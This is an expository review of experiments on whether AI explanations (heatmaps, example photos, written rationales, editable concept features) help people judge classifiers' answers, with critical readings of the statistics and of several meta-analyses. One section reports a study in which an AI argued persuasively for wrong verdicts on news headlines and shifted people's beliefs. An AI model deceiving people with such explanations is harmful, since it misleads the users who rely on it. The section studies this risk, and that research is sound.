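If the AI compares the wrong parts of a bird, a person might expose the mistake by choosing better ones. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look...* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) tested this with an interactive version of CHM-Corr. Users could select patches of the photo, and the AI would compare only those and predict again. In one case, the AI called a cardinal a summer tanager, another red bird, when it used only patches of the body. It gave the right answer once the user added the beak. Users still had to accept or reject the AI's original label.

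Eighteen people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about photos from a pool in which half the labels were wrong. People with the interactive version tried new selections about twice per photo. They were right 73.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% with fixed explanations (p = 0.75), and rejected 59.4% of wrong labels, compared with 60.1%. The results show no sign that interaction helped, though an experiment this small could miss a true difference of about 5 points.

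People seemed to trust the AI's answer more when it stayed the same after they changed the patches, whether or not it was right. They rejected 65.4% of wrong labels when their selections led the AI to the right species, but only 52.6% when the AI kept repeating its mistake. They accepted 90.8% of correct labels when the AI's answer stayed the same, but only 75.2% when their selections changed it.

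The researchers suggest that interaction helped little because most of the birds were already centred and clearly visible. The classifier is also limited to its first 50 similar images, so if none of them shows the right species, no selection of patches can produce the right answer. For one chipping sparrow, the user's selections changed the label from Baird's sparrow to clay-coloured, vesper and savannah sparrow, all of them wrong.

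## What happens when the explanation is wrong

If people treat an explanation as evidence, a bad one should make them less willing to accept the AI's answer. Researchers can test this by giving everyone the same answers and changing only the quality of the explanations. In an early version of this test, people who saw random highlights in the hotel reviews still agreed with the AI more often than people who saw only its label.

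Even when the AI's answer is correct, an explanation can be wrong about how the AI reached it or about what the AI is classifying. For example, a heatmap might mark parts of a photo that the AI didn't use, or a sentence might say that a species has a grey head when it doesn't.

### Heatmaps that miss the face

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 Mechanical Turk workers to guess people's ages from photos of their faces. People and AI systems are both moderately good at this and often disagree, so each could correct the other. The AI had been more accurate than earlier human guesses on half of the photos and less accurate on the other half. Each group had about 83 people, and each person made ten guesses.

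Every group with heatmaps saw predictions from the same neural network. One group saw that network's own heatmaps. They were made with integrated gradients, a method that adds up each pixel's influence on the prediction as the photo fades in from a blank image. These heatmaps mostly marked the skin around the eyes, wrinkles, and the mouth and nose.

Another group saw heatmaps from a deliberately faulty network. The researchers had trained it on photos they edited so that older people had brighter backgrounds, and its heatmaps therefore often marked the wall behind the face. A further group saw random blotches near the edge of the photo, unconnected to any network.

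| What participants saw | Average error | How reasonable the heatmaps seemed (out of 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photo only | 10.0 years | |
| Photo and predicted age | 8.4 years | |
| Prediction and the AI's own heatmap | 8.0 years | 5.37 |
| Prediction and a faulty network's heatmap | 8.5 years | 5.05 |
| Prediction and a random heatmap | 8.7 years | 4.71 |

The AI's predictions helped, but the quality of the heatmaps made no significant difference. The AI's own heatmaps did no better than a cartoon. A group that saw no heatmaps, but was introduced to the AI as a fallible teammate called Pat, also had an average error of 8.0 years.

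Errors were 0.7 years larger with random heatmaps than with real ones, which is the expected direction. Given the published margins of error, the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 1.4 years, so the experiment rules out a large effect of heatmap quality but not a modest one.

Chu and colleagues also measured how far people's guesses were from the AI's. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who saw real heatmaps guessed 0.4 years closer to it, and those who saw faulty or random ones guessed 0.5 years further away. None of these differences was statistically significant.

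Some participants did notice the faults. One wrote that the AI "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but went along with it because the ages sounded mostly right. That isn't unreasonable, because someone who can see the face can judge directly whether 45 is plausible, and a strange heatmap is little evidence either way.

Even a good heatmap gives people little information about someone's age. It can mark the wrinkles around the eyes, but not show whether they suggest an age of 45 or 55. When people saw real heatmaps without the prediction, their errors fell by only about half a year, which could be chance. A short written guide to the parts of the face that matter, shown with some sample heatmaps before the task, reduced errors by 1.2 years, a significant improvement. If real heatmaps helped so little, replacing them with random ones couldn't do much harm.

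### How far a heatmap can drift

Heatmap quality should matter more when people can't do the task without the heatmap. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, created such a task with artificial curves and a simulated AI that sorted them into two classes. Each curve had 200 points and was the sum of two parts:

curve = random walk + feature

The feature, a peak for class A or a valley for class B, covered 30 points at a random position. The random walk produced peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people couldn't pick out the feature by eye. The heatmap showed where it was, and people then had to look at the curve there to see whether it was a peak or a valley.

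The 200 participants had to work out this rule for themselves. They predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves, with feedback after each one, and then for 20 more without feedback. Depending on the group, the heatmap covered the whole feature or was shifted sideways to cover only 85%, 70% or 55% of it. The largest shift was only 13 or 14 points.

| Share of the feature that the heatmap covered | Correct predictions | People who could describe the rule |
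| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The drop in accuracy between 85% and 70% coverage was significant (p = 0.006), but lowering coverage further to 55% made little difference because people were already close to guessing. The comparison between 100% and 85% coverage was inconclusive, since the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2.

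The averages don't show how divided the results were in the group with perfect heatmaps. Of its 51 members, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many others did no better than chance. With 70% or 55% coverage, nobody got more than 15 right. Shifting the heatmap therefore mostly reduced the number of people who did well, since those who couldn't make sense of a perfect heatmap had no benefit to lose.

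People were poor judges of whether they had understood. In the group with the least accurate heatmaps, 37% said they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect ones.

This experiment measures how well people predict what an AI will do. The results with birds and leaves showed that this is a different skill from judging whether the AI is right. Participants also practised with heatmaps of the same quality as those in the test, so poor heatmaps may have stopped them from learning the rule. Someone who already knew the rule might cope with a small shift.

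### Photos and descriptions that don't match the label

When an explanation consists of three example photos, it is easy to spot the error if they show three different birds, whereas errors in a heatmap can be hard to recognise. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, used this kind of easily spotted error in an experiment with 136 people, many of them birders. Each person identified 12 birds, first alone and then after seeing the AI's label with an explanation. The AI labelled six birds correctly and six incorrectly, and three of the explanations in each group were wrong.

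Some participants saw the three training photos most similar to the bird. The researchers counted this explanation as incorrect if at least two of the photos showed a species other than the one the AI had named. In one example, the AI correctly labelled a Nashville warbler, but the photos showed a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart. The display didn't name the birds in the photos. Other participants saw a machine-written sentence about the bird's colours and markings. This explanation counted as incorrect if it didn't fit the species the AI had named.

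A short identification test divided participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. The 12 birds in the main task were much harder to identify. The published gains imply that, without help, non-experts identified only 6% to 8% of them and experts a little under half.

| Non-experts' final accuracy | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
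| Descriptions | 48.8% | 42.9% |
| Example photos | 49.3% | 36.7% |

Copying every label would score 50%, so non-experts with correct explanations were probably doing little more than copying. When the AI was right and their first answer was wrong, non-experts switched to its answer 26 percentage points less often if the photos didn't match the label (p = 0.01). Errors in the descriptions changed this rate by only 3 points (p = 0.68). Noticing those errors takes some knowledge of the species, and Morrison and colleagues admit that many of the descriptions were general enough to fit several birds.

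Experts also responded to mismatched photos, which sometimes helped them. When they had identified a bird correctly and the AI then contradicted them, they kept their answer 57% of the time if the photos didn't match the AI's label, but only 29% of the time if all three did. Photos that matched the wrong label could therefore mislead even experts, as the nearest images had misled people in the dog experiment.

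These percentages come from only one or two decisions per expert, so they are rough. The experiment also had no label-only group, so we can't tell whether matching photos made people more trusting or mismatched ones made them more suspicious.

Morrison and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations, adding words such as "definitely" to some and "might be" to others. This had no detectable effect on how people used the advice.

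### Wrong reasons for right answers

A wrong explanation might cause harm only later, if people remember the false reasons and use them when working without the AI. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Be Fooled* by asking 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants first read a short description of each style. They then classified six buildings alone, 12 with the help assigned to their group, and six more alone.

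The language model GPT-4o supplied the labels and explanations, and the researchers made sure every label was correct. The incorrect explanations pointed to features visible in the photo but justified the label with characteristics of the other styles. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored their descriptions.

| Group (40 people each) | Accuracy before help | Accuracy with help | Accuracy after help ended | Score for descriptions |
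| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 54% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Label only | 52% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Label and correct explanation | 59% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Label and incorrect explanation | 52% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

(The figures for accuracy before help are calculated from the published changes.)

While people had help, incorrect explanations made them less accurate than correct ones did (p = 0.021). Every label was right, so people with incorrect explanations rejected more good advice. The difference was 6.5 points, or less than one building per person, and people with incorrect explanations did about as well as those with only the label.

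The evidence for later harm is much weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. After the AI help ended, people who had seen incorrect explanations scored 9 points lower than those who had seen correct ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.085). *Don't be Fooled* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, called this difference significant and counted it as support for the hypothesis, whereas the published version says the data don't support the hypothesis.

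Most of that difference also existed from the start. The group with correct explanations began about 7 points ahead and improved by 13.7 points from the first test to the last, compared with 11.2 points for the group with incorrect explanations. The label-only group improved by 13.8 points, so there is no sign that correct explanations taught people anything beyond what they learned from labelled buildings.

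Spitzer and colleagues also point out that accuracy fell sharply when the help ended, and fell most in the group with incorrect explanations. But people had just lost access to an AI that was always right, and accuracy fell almost as much in the label-only group (about 22.5 points) as in the group with incorrect explanations (22.7 points). The drop is therefore no sign that incorrect explanations damaged what people had learned.

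People's descriptions of the styles are better evidence of harm. Those who had seen incorrect explanations described the styles less accurately than those who had seen only labels (p = 0.046), though not significantly less accurately than those who had correct explanations or no AI. They may have picked up some false ideas about the styles without becoming noticeably worse at recognising them. The test was small, with six buildings per person. The whole session took about 15 minutes, so longer exposure could have a different effect.

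### Doctors and chest X-rays

Most people in the architecture experiment knew little about the subject. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) studied 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The AI was right 70% of the time.

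Each participant judged 80 X-rays with suggestions from an AI. For 20 X-rays the suggestion came alone, for 20 it came with a Grad-CAM heatmap, for 20 with a written explanation, and for 20 with both. The researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI, so that a bad experience with one kind of explanation wouldn't affect how they treated the next. The written explanations came from a model trained on radiology reports, so they read like a colleague's notes.

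Three experienced radiologists judged whether each suggestion was right and rated how much correct information its explanation contained, on a scale from 1 to 7. These were separate judgments because an explanation can contain correct information and still support the wrong diagnosis. For instance, it might accurately describe a shadow in the lower lung but attribute it to the wrong disease.

Written explanations alone led participants to rely too much on the AI. Adding a heatmap reduced this, and the combination was the most useful of the three kinds of explanation. Heatmaps did better here than in most of the image experiments, which may be because a doctor can check the text against the heatmap. If the text describes fluid at the base of the left lung and the heatmap marks the right shoulder, at least one of them is wrong.

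The effect of an explanation's quality depended on whether the AI was right. Kayser and colleagues distinguish four cases:

| | Explanation mostly correct | Explanation mostly incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | Convincing: people accept a correct finding | Confusing: people doubt a correct finding |
| AI wrong | Misleading: people accept a wrong finding | Revealing: people notice the mistake |

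Explanations improved people's decisions in the "convincing" and "revealing" cases and made them worse in the other two. So the doctors used the explanations as evidence, which the workers guessing ages barely did, but this meant accurate statements could lead the doctors to accept a wrong diagnosis.

Training doesn't seem to be enough to keep people from being misled by a persuasive explanation, although the Snapchat moderators were not misled by planted errors. The participants in this experiment knew enough to follow a radiology note but were not specialists. The experiment can't show how reliance changes with expertise because it included neither lay people nor radiologists.

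### Explanations written to deceive

The errors described so far were accidents or imitations of accidents. A language model can also be used to argue deliberately for a false claim, with whichever reasons sound best. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which people rated how much they believed true and false news headlines, saw an AI's verdict with an explanation, and rated the headlines again. The AI was either honest, giving the correct verdict and explaining why, or deceptive, giving the wrong verdict and arguing for it.

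Among the 1,199 people who rated headlines, deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by an estimated 0.40 for true headlines (p < 0.0001) and 0.29 for false ones (p = 0.003). The researchers did not preregister this comparison. They suggest that deceptive explanations, like fake news, may be more persuasive because they are novel and emotional.

Deceptive explanations may have changed beliefs more simply because of what people believed beforehand. The study measured the size of each change, regardless of direction. Someone who already believes a true headline can't move much when an honest AI confirms it, but can move a long way when a deceptive AI denies it. If people's first ratings mostly leaned toward the correct answer, deceptive explanations would produce larger changes even if they were no better written. The comparison shows that false arguments can shift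 beliefs substantially, but it is weaker evidence that deception is more persuasive in itself.

According to a summary of the study on the website beSpacific, neither a tendency to think reflectively nor lower trust in AI reliably protected people from deceptive explanations. The quality of the argument mattered more, as people found these explanations less credible when the stated reason didn't logically support the verdict. Readers can notice such a gap without knowing whether the headline is true, but they need outside knowledge to refute a valid argument from a false premise.

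### Recognising a fault

The age-guessing result differs from the others, perhaps because an explanation's errors matter only to people who can tell what the explanation implies about the answer. Highlighted wrinkles don't imply any particular age, so misplaced highlights don't contradict one. But a mismatched bird photo seems to contradict the label, and so does a description of Georgian windows under the label "Art Deco". In the experiment with artificial curves, the quality of the heatmap mattered because some people had worked out how to use it.

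People can understand an explanation without noticing that it is wrong. They tend to reject the AI's answer when they notice the error, but an error they miss may persuade them, as GPT-3.5's wrong accounts of toxic posts persuaded moderators in *BIASX*. So making explanations easier to understand can also make their mistakes more harmful, unless people have some way to check them.

This account came after the results, and the experiments differ in other ways. People guessing an age can compromise between their own estimate and the AI's, while people naming a bird must choose one answer. A direct test would keep the task the same and teach only half the participants how to read the explanation. If the account is right, faulty explanations should mainly affect the people who were taught.

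Even people who recognise a bad explanation benefit only if bad explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and its explanation is visibly faulty in 10% of the cases where it is right and 40% of the cases where it is wrong. Among the answers with a faulty explanation, the share that are right is then

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 50%

A visible fault is a good reason for doubt in this case. But if faults are equally common with right and wrong answers, 80% of the answers with a faulty explanation are still right, and people who reject them mostly reject good advice. Morrison and colleagues deliberately made faults equally common with both, so their non-experts lost accuracy by reacting to faults, which might have helped them with an ordinary classifier.

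## Naming the features of phishing emails and sparrows

With most classifiers, a separate program produces the explanation, so the explanation can be wrong even when the label is right. A concept bottleneck model calculates the label only from the features it shows as its explanation. If it mislabels a sparrow, the reason may be that it missed the bird's striped chest, and a person who can see the stripes may be able to correct the label.

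Bogani and colleagues tested whether people benefit from this, using the same design for phishing emails and sparrows. People who saw the features did better on both tasks than people without an AI. The evidence that features help more than a plain label is weaker, and the evidence that correcting the features helps is weaker still.

### From features to a label

The name comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which gives the hypothetical example of a radiologist grading arthritis from a knee X-ray. The model estimates ten signs, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and computes the grade from them. If the radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change that value, and the model recomputes the grade.

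The bird classifier in Bogani and colleagues' experiment works in three steps:

1. A pretrained neural network turns the photo into a list of numbers.
2. Six small classifiers, one per feature, use that list to give each feature a value between −1 (absent) and 1 (present).
3. The model multiplies each value by a learned weight and adds up the results.

score = Σ w_j · c_j

Here c_j is the value of feature j and w_j is its weight, which is positive for signs of a Savannah sparrow and negative for signs of a Le Conte's sparrow. The AI answers "Savannah" if the score is zero or more.

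Suppose the score is −0.5, so the AI labels the bird "Le Conte's", and "striped chest" has a weight of 1 and a value of −0.4. If the user clicks the grey "striped chest" box, the value becomes 1, the score rises to 0.9 and the label changes to "Savannah". A second click restores the original value.

The boxes show only whether each value is above or below zero, so two birds with the same blue boxes can get different labels. The instructions warned participants about this.

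Correcting the boxes can fix most wrong bird labels but few wrong email labels. The two sparrows differ on all six features, according to the bird collection's annotations, so if every box is right, every feature indicates the right species. A wrong label therefore always comes with at least one wrong box. Given the true features, the model labelled all 59 test photos correctly, compared with 81.4% when it had to detect the features itself. For emails, the true features raised accuracy only from 92.3% to about 93%.

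### Simulated users and small experiments

Koh and colleagues tested corrections without people, using a program to replace the model's values with the true ones. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten signs reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. They acknowledged that their bird results assumed experts who never misjudge a feature, and that showing a real benefit to radiologists would require careful human studies. Researchers still use such simulations, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026).

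Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, ran two studies with people. In the first, 104 people played blackjack with an AI that suggested moves based on features such as the total of the player's cards. Seeing the features improved play (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test). But only 23 of the 52 players who could adjust the features did so, and they were not significantly more accurate than the other 29. In the second study, 12 doctors diagnosed skin conditions. People's adjustments often made the feature values more accurate without improving the AI's answer. Furby and colleagues conclude that the AI weighed the features differently than people did.

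Bogani and colleagues object that there were only 13 players per group, that blackjack is an unusual use for these models, and that players had to adjust yes-or-no features with a slider. They also point out that no group worked without an AI. Everyone played one game without it at the start, but comparing that game with later ones can't separate the AI's effect from the effect of practice.

They make similar objections to *State2Explanation* (2023), which had 15 people per group. Players of Connect 4 and a moon-landing game watched an expert program that gave reasons for its moves, such as "creates a three-in-a-row". In Connect 4, players given reasons improved more than those told only the moves. But the researchers tested how well people played alone before and after watching the program, so the result is about teaching people rather than helping them decide.

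A phishing experiment in *PiMRef* (2025) had 20 volunteers and no group that saw only a verdict. All five phishing emails imitated conference or journal invitations, and all five genuine emails were account-security notices, so anyone who noticed the pattern could have classified every email correctly.

### The emails, the sparrows and their features

Bogani and colleagues took their emails from a collection described in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025). The collection includes machine-written variants as well as real emails, mostly from older public collections, but participants saw only emails written by people. Three features suggested fraud: a warning about a problem, time pressure and a request to open an attachment. The other three suggested a legitimate email: news from an existing service, a matter-of-fact tone and a request for a reply.

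The researchers removed senders' addresses and replaced names with placeholders so that people couldn't spot fraud from cues the AI didn't use. This makes the test of the features cleaner but the task less realistic. When Toth and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro the sender, links and attachment names as well as the text, the number of legitimate emails it mistook for phishing fell from 398 to 215.

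The bird photos came from CUB, the collection used in the earlier bird experiments. Bogani and colleagues kept only photos that clearly showed the parts of the bird relevant to all six features, so people had a good chance of checking the boxes.

The AI detected some features poorly. Judging from its published scores, it found a striped chest in about 54 of the 59 test photos of these sparrows, although only 30 showed the species annotated as having one. It recognised about five of the 67 test emails that asked the reader to open an attachment.

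Two of the bird features also had misleading names. The AI had learned to detect a "brown crown", but participants read "crested head", which the instructions explained as a small tuft of feathers. They read "warm-coloured eyebrow" for a feature that the collection calls a buff nape, which is on the back of the neck. A participant could therefore check a box carefully but look for a different feature from the one the AI had learned to detect.

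Each participant judged ten items, five from each class. The AI was right on eight and wrong on two, one from each class. After exclusions, 363 people remained in the email experiment and 342 in the bird experiment, with 85 to 95 in each group.

### What the features changed

| What participants saw | Emails: correct answers | Birds: correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email or photo only | 76% | 73% |
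| AI's label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and features | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable features | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three groups with an AI did significantly better than the group without one, and did not differ significantly from each other. On birds, both groups that saw features did significantly better than the group without an AI (p = 0.016 and p = 0.005), but the label-only group did not (p = 0.512). Neither group that saw features did significantly better than the label-only group.

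Label-only support raised accuracy by 6 points on birds and 5 points on emails, but only the email gain was significant. Bogani and colleagues say that a label alone does not improve accuracy on birds. However, the bird estimates are less precise than the email ones, so the experiments give no reason to think that a label helps less with birds.

The features helped most clearly on emails that the AI got wrong. People who saw fixed features classified 68% of these correctly, compared with 55% of people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). Judging from the averages, both groups were right on about 87% of the emails that the AI got right. So people who saw the features followed right labels about 55 points more often than wrong ones, compared with about 42 points for people who saw only the label. Most explanations in the earlier experiments made people agree more with the AI in general, whereas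 these seem to have helped people notice its mistakes.

This result comes from fewer than 200 judgements per group on only six emails. The group with editable features saw the same boxes, but its advantage over the label-only group was smaller and not significant. People with features also did about as well on these emails as people without an AI, so the features may only have prevented the harm of a wrong label.

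The results for birds were different. When the AI was right, people with fixed features were right 90% of the time and the label-only group 85%. When it was wrong, both groups were right only about half the time. This looks more like persuasion, although the differences between these groups were not significant. It is surprising that the features didn't help more when the AI was wrong, because every wrong bird label came with at least one wrong box. People with editable boxes changed only 33% of the features the AI had misdetected (and 5% of those it had detected correctly), so many probably didn't compare each box with the photo.

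Besides the boxes, the groups with features got instructions that listed the six features and the species each one suggested, with pictures showing where to look. The other groups saw only three example photos of each species. This lesson could have helped even if the AI had never shown a feature, much as a written guide helped people guess ages from faces. To separate the effect of the lesson from that of the boxes, the researchers would have needed a group that got the lesson but saw only labels.

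Attention checks also excluded far more people from some groups than from others. In the bird experiment, 130 people in the no-AI group failed a check, compared with 38 in the label-only group, 19 in the group with fixed features and 9 in the group with editable ones. The checks were hidden in text on the screen, and people without an AI may not have expected any text there. If careless people are also worse at identifying birds, excluding them would have raised average accuracy most in the groups with the least help, making the features look less useful than they are.

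The researchers assigned the last 151 participants to particular groups, rather than at random, to replace people they had lost. They report that the results were the same for the first 400 participants alone.

### Comparing the teams with the AI

People given features scored 82% or 83%, higher than both the AI (80%) and people working without an AI. Few of the earlier experiments found such complementary performance. On emails, the label-only group also achieved it, with 81%. But the leads over the AI are small, at most a little over two standard errors, and those standard errors don't account for the small number of different emails and photos.

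The 80% is close to the AI's usual accuracy on the sparrows, so the result for birds should hold for an ordinary mix of similar photos. But on emails, the AI is usually right 92.3% of the time. If people followed the AI's right and wrong labels as often as they did here, those with fixed features would score about 85% on the usual mix, well below the AI alone. They would probably do somewhat better, because the researchers chose some of the emails for their difficulty.

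### People who edited the features

The strongest claim for editing is based only on the people who edited. Of the 86 people who could edit the bird features, 30 never changed one. Without them, the group's accuracy rises from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049).

This comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups. People who bother to click on boxes may also look at the photos more carefully, and the label-only group still includes everyone who wouldn't have bothered. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain that selecting people by what they do after assignment can bias a result in either direction and by any amount. They found this or a similar practice in 35 of 75 political science experiments.

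A heart disease trial from the 1960s and 1970s shows how large such differences can be. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) recounts that men who reliably took their placebo were 10.9 percentage points more likely to survive for five years than men who did not. Because the pills were inactive, the difference presumably came from the kind of men who took them reliably. Murray and Hernán had earlier reduced this difference to 2.5 points by adjusting for many measures of the men's health and habits. Bogani and colleagues had no comparably detailed information about their participants.

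A better comparison is between the groups with fixed and editable features, which saw the same boxes, but only one group could change them. Their accuracy was 82% and 83% on birds, and 83% in both groups on emails, so being able to edit the features made no measurable difference.

The same comparison gives a rough estimate of how much editing helped the people who did it. The published averages imply that the 30 non-editors scored about 77%, 9 points lower than the editors. If the option to edit made no difference to people who never used it, the 1-point gain on birds came entirely from the 65% who did, and editing improved their accuracy by 1/0.65, or about 1.5 points. Most of the 9-point difference would then be due to differences between the people who edited and those who didn't, not to editing itself. The true effect of editing could be several points larger than this estimate, or negative.

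Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection may explain part of the result, but they argue that it is unlikely to explain all of it. If editors were simply better at everything, dropping non-editors should have brought a comparable improvement on emails, and it did not.

The supplementary tables weaken this reply. On emails, the odds of a correct answer were 1.65 times those of the no-AI group for everyone with editable features, and 2.04 times for the editors alone. On birds, the ratios were 1.98 and 2.69. Dropping the non-editors therefore raised the ratio by 36% on birds and by not much less, 24%, on emails, although the editors' lead over the label-only group on emails was not significant.

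Editing an email's features was a little like taking the placebo in the heart trial, because correcting them could rarely fix a wrong label. Participants who edited features were also no more accurate on the emails they edited than on the others. If they still did better overall than participants who made no edits, self-selection is a natural explanation. Self-selection could also matter more for birds, because looking closely at a photo is more likely to reveal the answer than looking closely at an email.

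In the bird experiment, people were right 88% of the time when they edited at least one feature of a bird and 79% of the time when they edited none. This difference was not only because better participants were more likely to edit. It remained significant among people who edited at least once, in an analysis that allowed for differences between people and between photos.

But people chose which photos to edit, and someone who clearly saw stripes may have clicked the box because they already knew the answer. The instructions also asked people to correct the features when they agreed with the label, so some edits may have come after the decision. An earlier bird experiment let people choose which parts of the photo the AI should compare, and it also found no measurable gain in accuracy from interaction.

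### A hard task, clear features and active use

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models are more likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, the features are easy to identify, and people actively use them. They randomized the kind of help people got, but none of these three conditions.

Task familiarity and feature clarity differ only between the experiments, and they change together. The emails were a familiar task with vague features, and the sparrows were an unfamiliar task with clearer ones. People did find the bird task harder, giving the highest possible confidence rating in 12% of their answers, compared with 25% for emails. When two of the researchers independently judged which features were present, they agreed 90% of the time for birds and 74% for emails. If features had clearly helped more on birds, we couldn't tell whether the cause was the harder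 task, the clearer features or some other difference, such as how often a correction can fix a label.

It isn't clear that the features helped more on birds than on emails. Adding them to the label raised accuracy by 2 points on emails and by 3 or 4 on birds, but none of these gains was significant. Among all participants, the only significant advantage over the label alone came from the vague features in the familiar task, on emails that the AI got wrong.

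An exploratory analysis of the bird experiment gives some support to the idea that editing is useful when the AI misdetects features. Among birds that the AI had labelled correctly, people who saw fixed features tended to reject the label more often when more boxes were wrong. People who could edit the features did not, and this difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.042). Perhaps correcting a box and seeing that the label stayed the same reassured them. But no bird in this analysis had more than two wrong boxes, and the trend within each group could easily be due to chance.

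Researchers could test the first two conditions separately by showing people the same sparrows with either precise or vague features, and by training some participants to recognise the species beforehand. To test the third condition, they could randomly require some participants to confirm or correct every box before answering. That would also show whether checking the features helps the one in three people who otherwise ignore them.

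## What reviews of many experiments find

In Bogani and colleagues' experiment, people were 2 to 4 points more accurate when they saw features as well as a label, but groups of about 90 people were too small to tell whether the difference was real. A meta-analysis can detect smaller effects because it pools many experiments. The meta-analyses so far have all found that people usually do better with an AI's help than without it, and that adding an explanation to the AI's answer makes little difference on average. The experiments covered very different tasks, though, and explanations seem to help much more with some than with others.

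### The average gain from an explanation

Accuracy varies more between people in some experiments than in others. To put the results on one scale, meta-analyses divide each difference by the standard deviation:

g = (average with explanations − average without) / standard deviation

By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In Nguyen and colleagues' label-only group for everyday objects, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 8 percentage points, so a g of 0.1 would be a difference of about 0.8 points.

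*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) started with 393 articles and kept the nine that had comparable designs and reported enough detail. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) did a similar analysis with 27 articles.

| Meta-analysis | Comparison group | Participants | g for AI with explanations | 95% confidence interval |
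| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schemmer and colleagues | People without an AI | 5,083 | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Schemmer and colleagues | People with the AI's answer only | 999 | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Haag | People without an AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Haag | People with the AI's answer only | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's answer. With a standard deviation of 8 points, Haag's estimate of the explanation's effect is 0.7 percentage points, or less than one extra correct answer in 100.

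Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poorly described random assignment or from excluding more than 10% of participants, as the sparrow experiment did. The estimated gain from explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. Haag also treats 68 comparisons as separate results although they come from at most 33 studies, so these intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

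The earlier meta-analysis has a different problem because it counts a confidence score as an explanation. Bansal and colleagues' label-only groups saw a confidence score along with the AI's answer, so the meta-analysis uses their experiments to compare people given explanations with unaided people, but not with people given only the AI's answer.

### Compared with the better of the person and the AI

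In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever was more accurate alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Explanations made no visible difference to how well people and AI did together compared with the better of the two alone. The estimate was −0.25 with explanations (interval −0.43 to −0.06) and −0.21 without them (−0.41 to −0.01). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work.

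Their data are a weak basis for that advice. Many of the conditions with and without explanations come from different experiments, which also differ in their tasks, participants and AIs. The intervals are also so wide that the analysis could easily miss an effect as small as the one Haag found. The analysis is better evidence that explanations don't make a large difference on average.

The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new experiments with generative AI, read them and extract the results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report in *AutoAnalysis* that the system's October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall pattern is the same, with people and AI together doing better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few of the experiments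 measured the AI alone.

This time, AI advice improved people's performance more when it came with an explanation (p = 0.002). The improvement is measured against people working without AI, so it includes the value of the AI's answer, and the AIs that gave explanations may have been better at their tasks. Explanations from language models could also be more useful than heatmaps. The paper describes the finding as exploratory because many such factors were tested without correcting for multiple comparisons.

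### What an average can hide

A pooled estimate near zero could mean that explanations never do much, or that they help in some experiments and do harm in others. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new study would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74. If the standard deviation is 8 points, that is between about 5 points less accuracy and 6 points more. The tasks in the studies included predicting reoffending, estimating the fat content of meals, judging toxic comments and naming dog breeds, so there is no reason to expect explanations to have the same effect in all of them.

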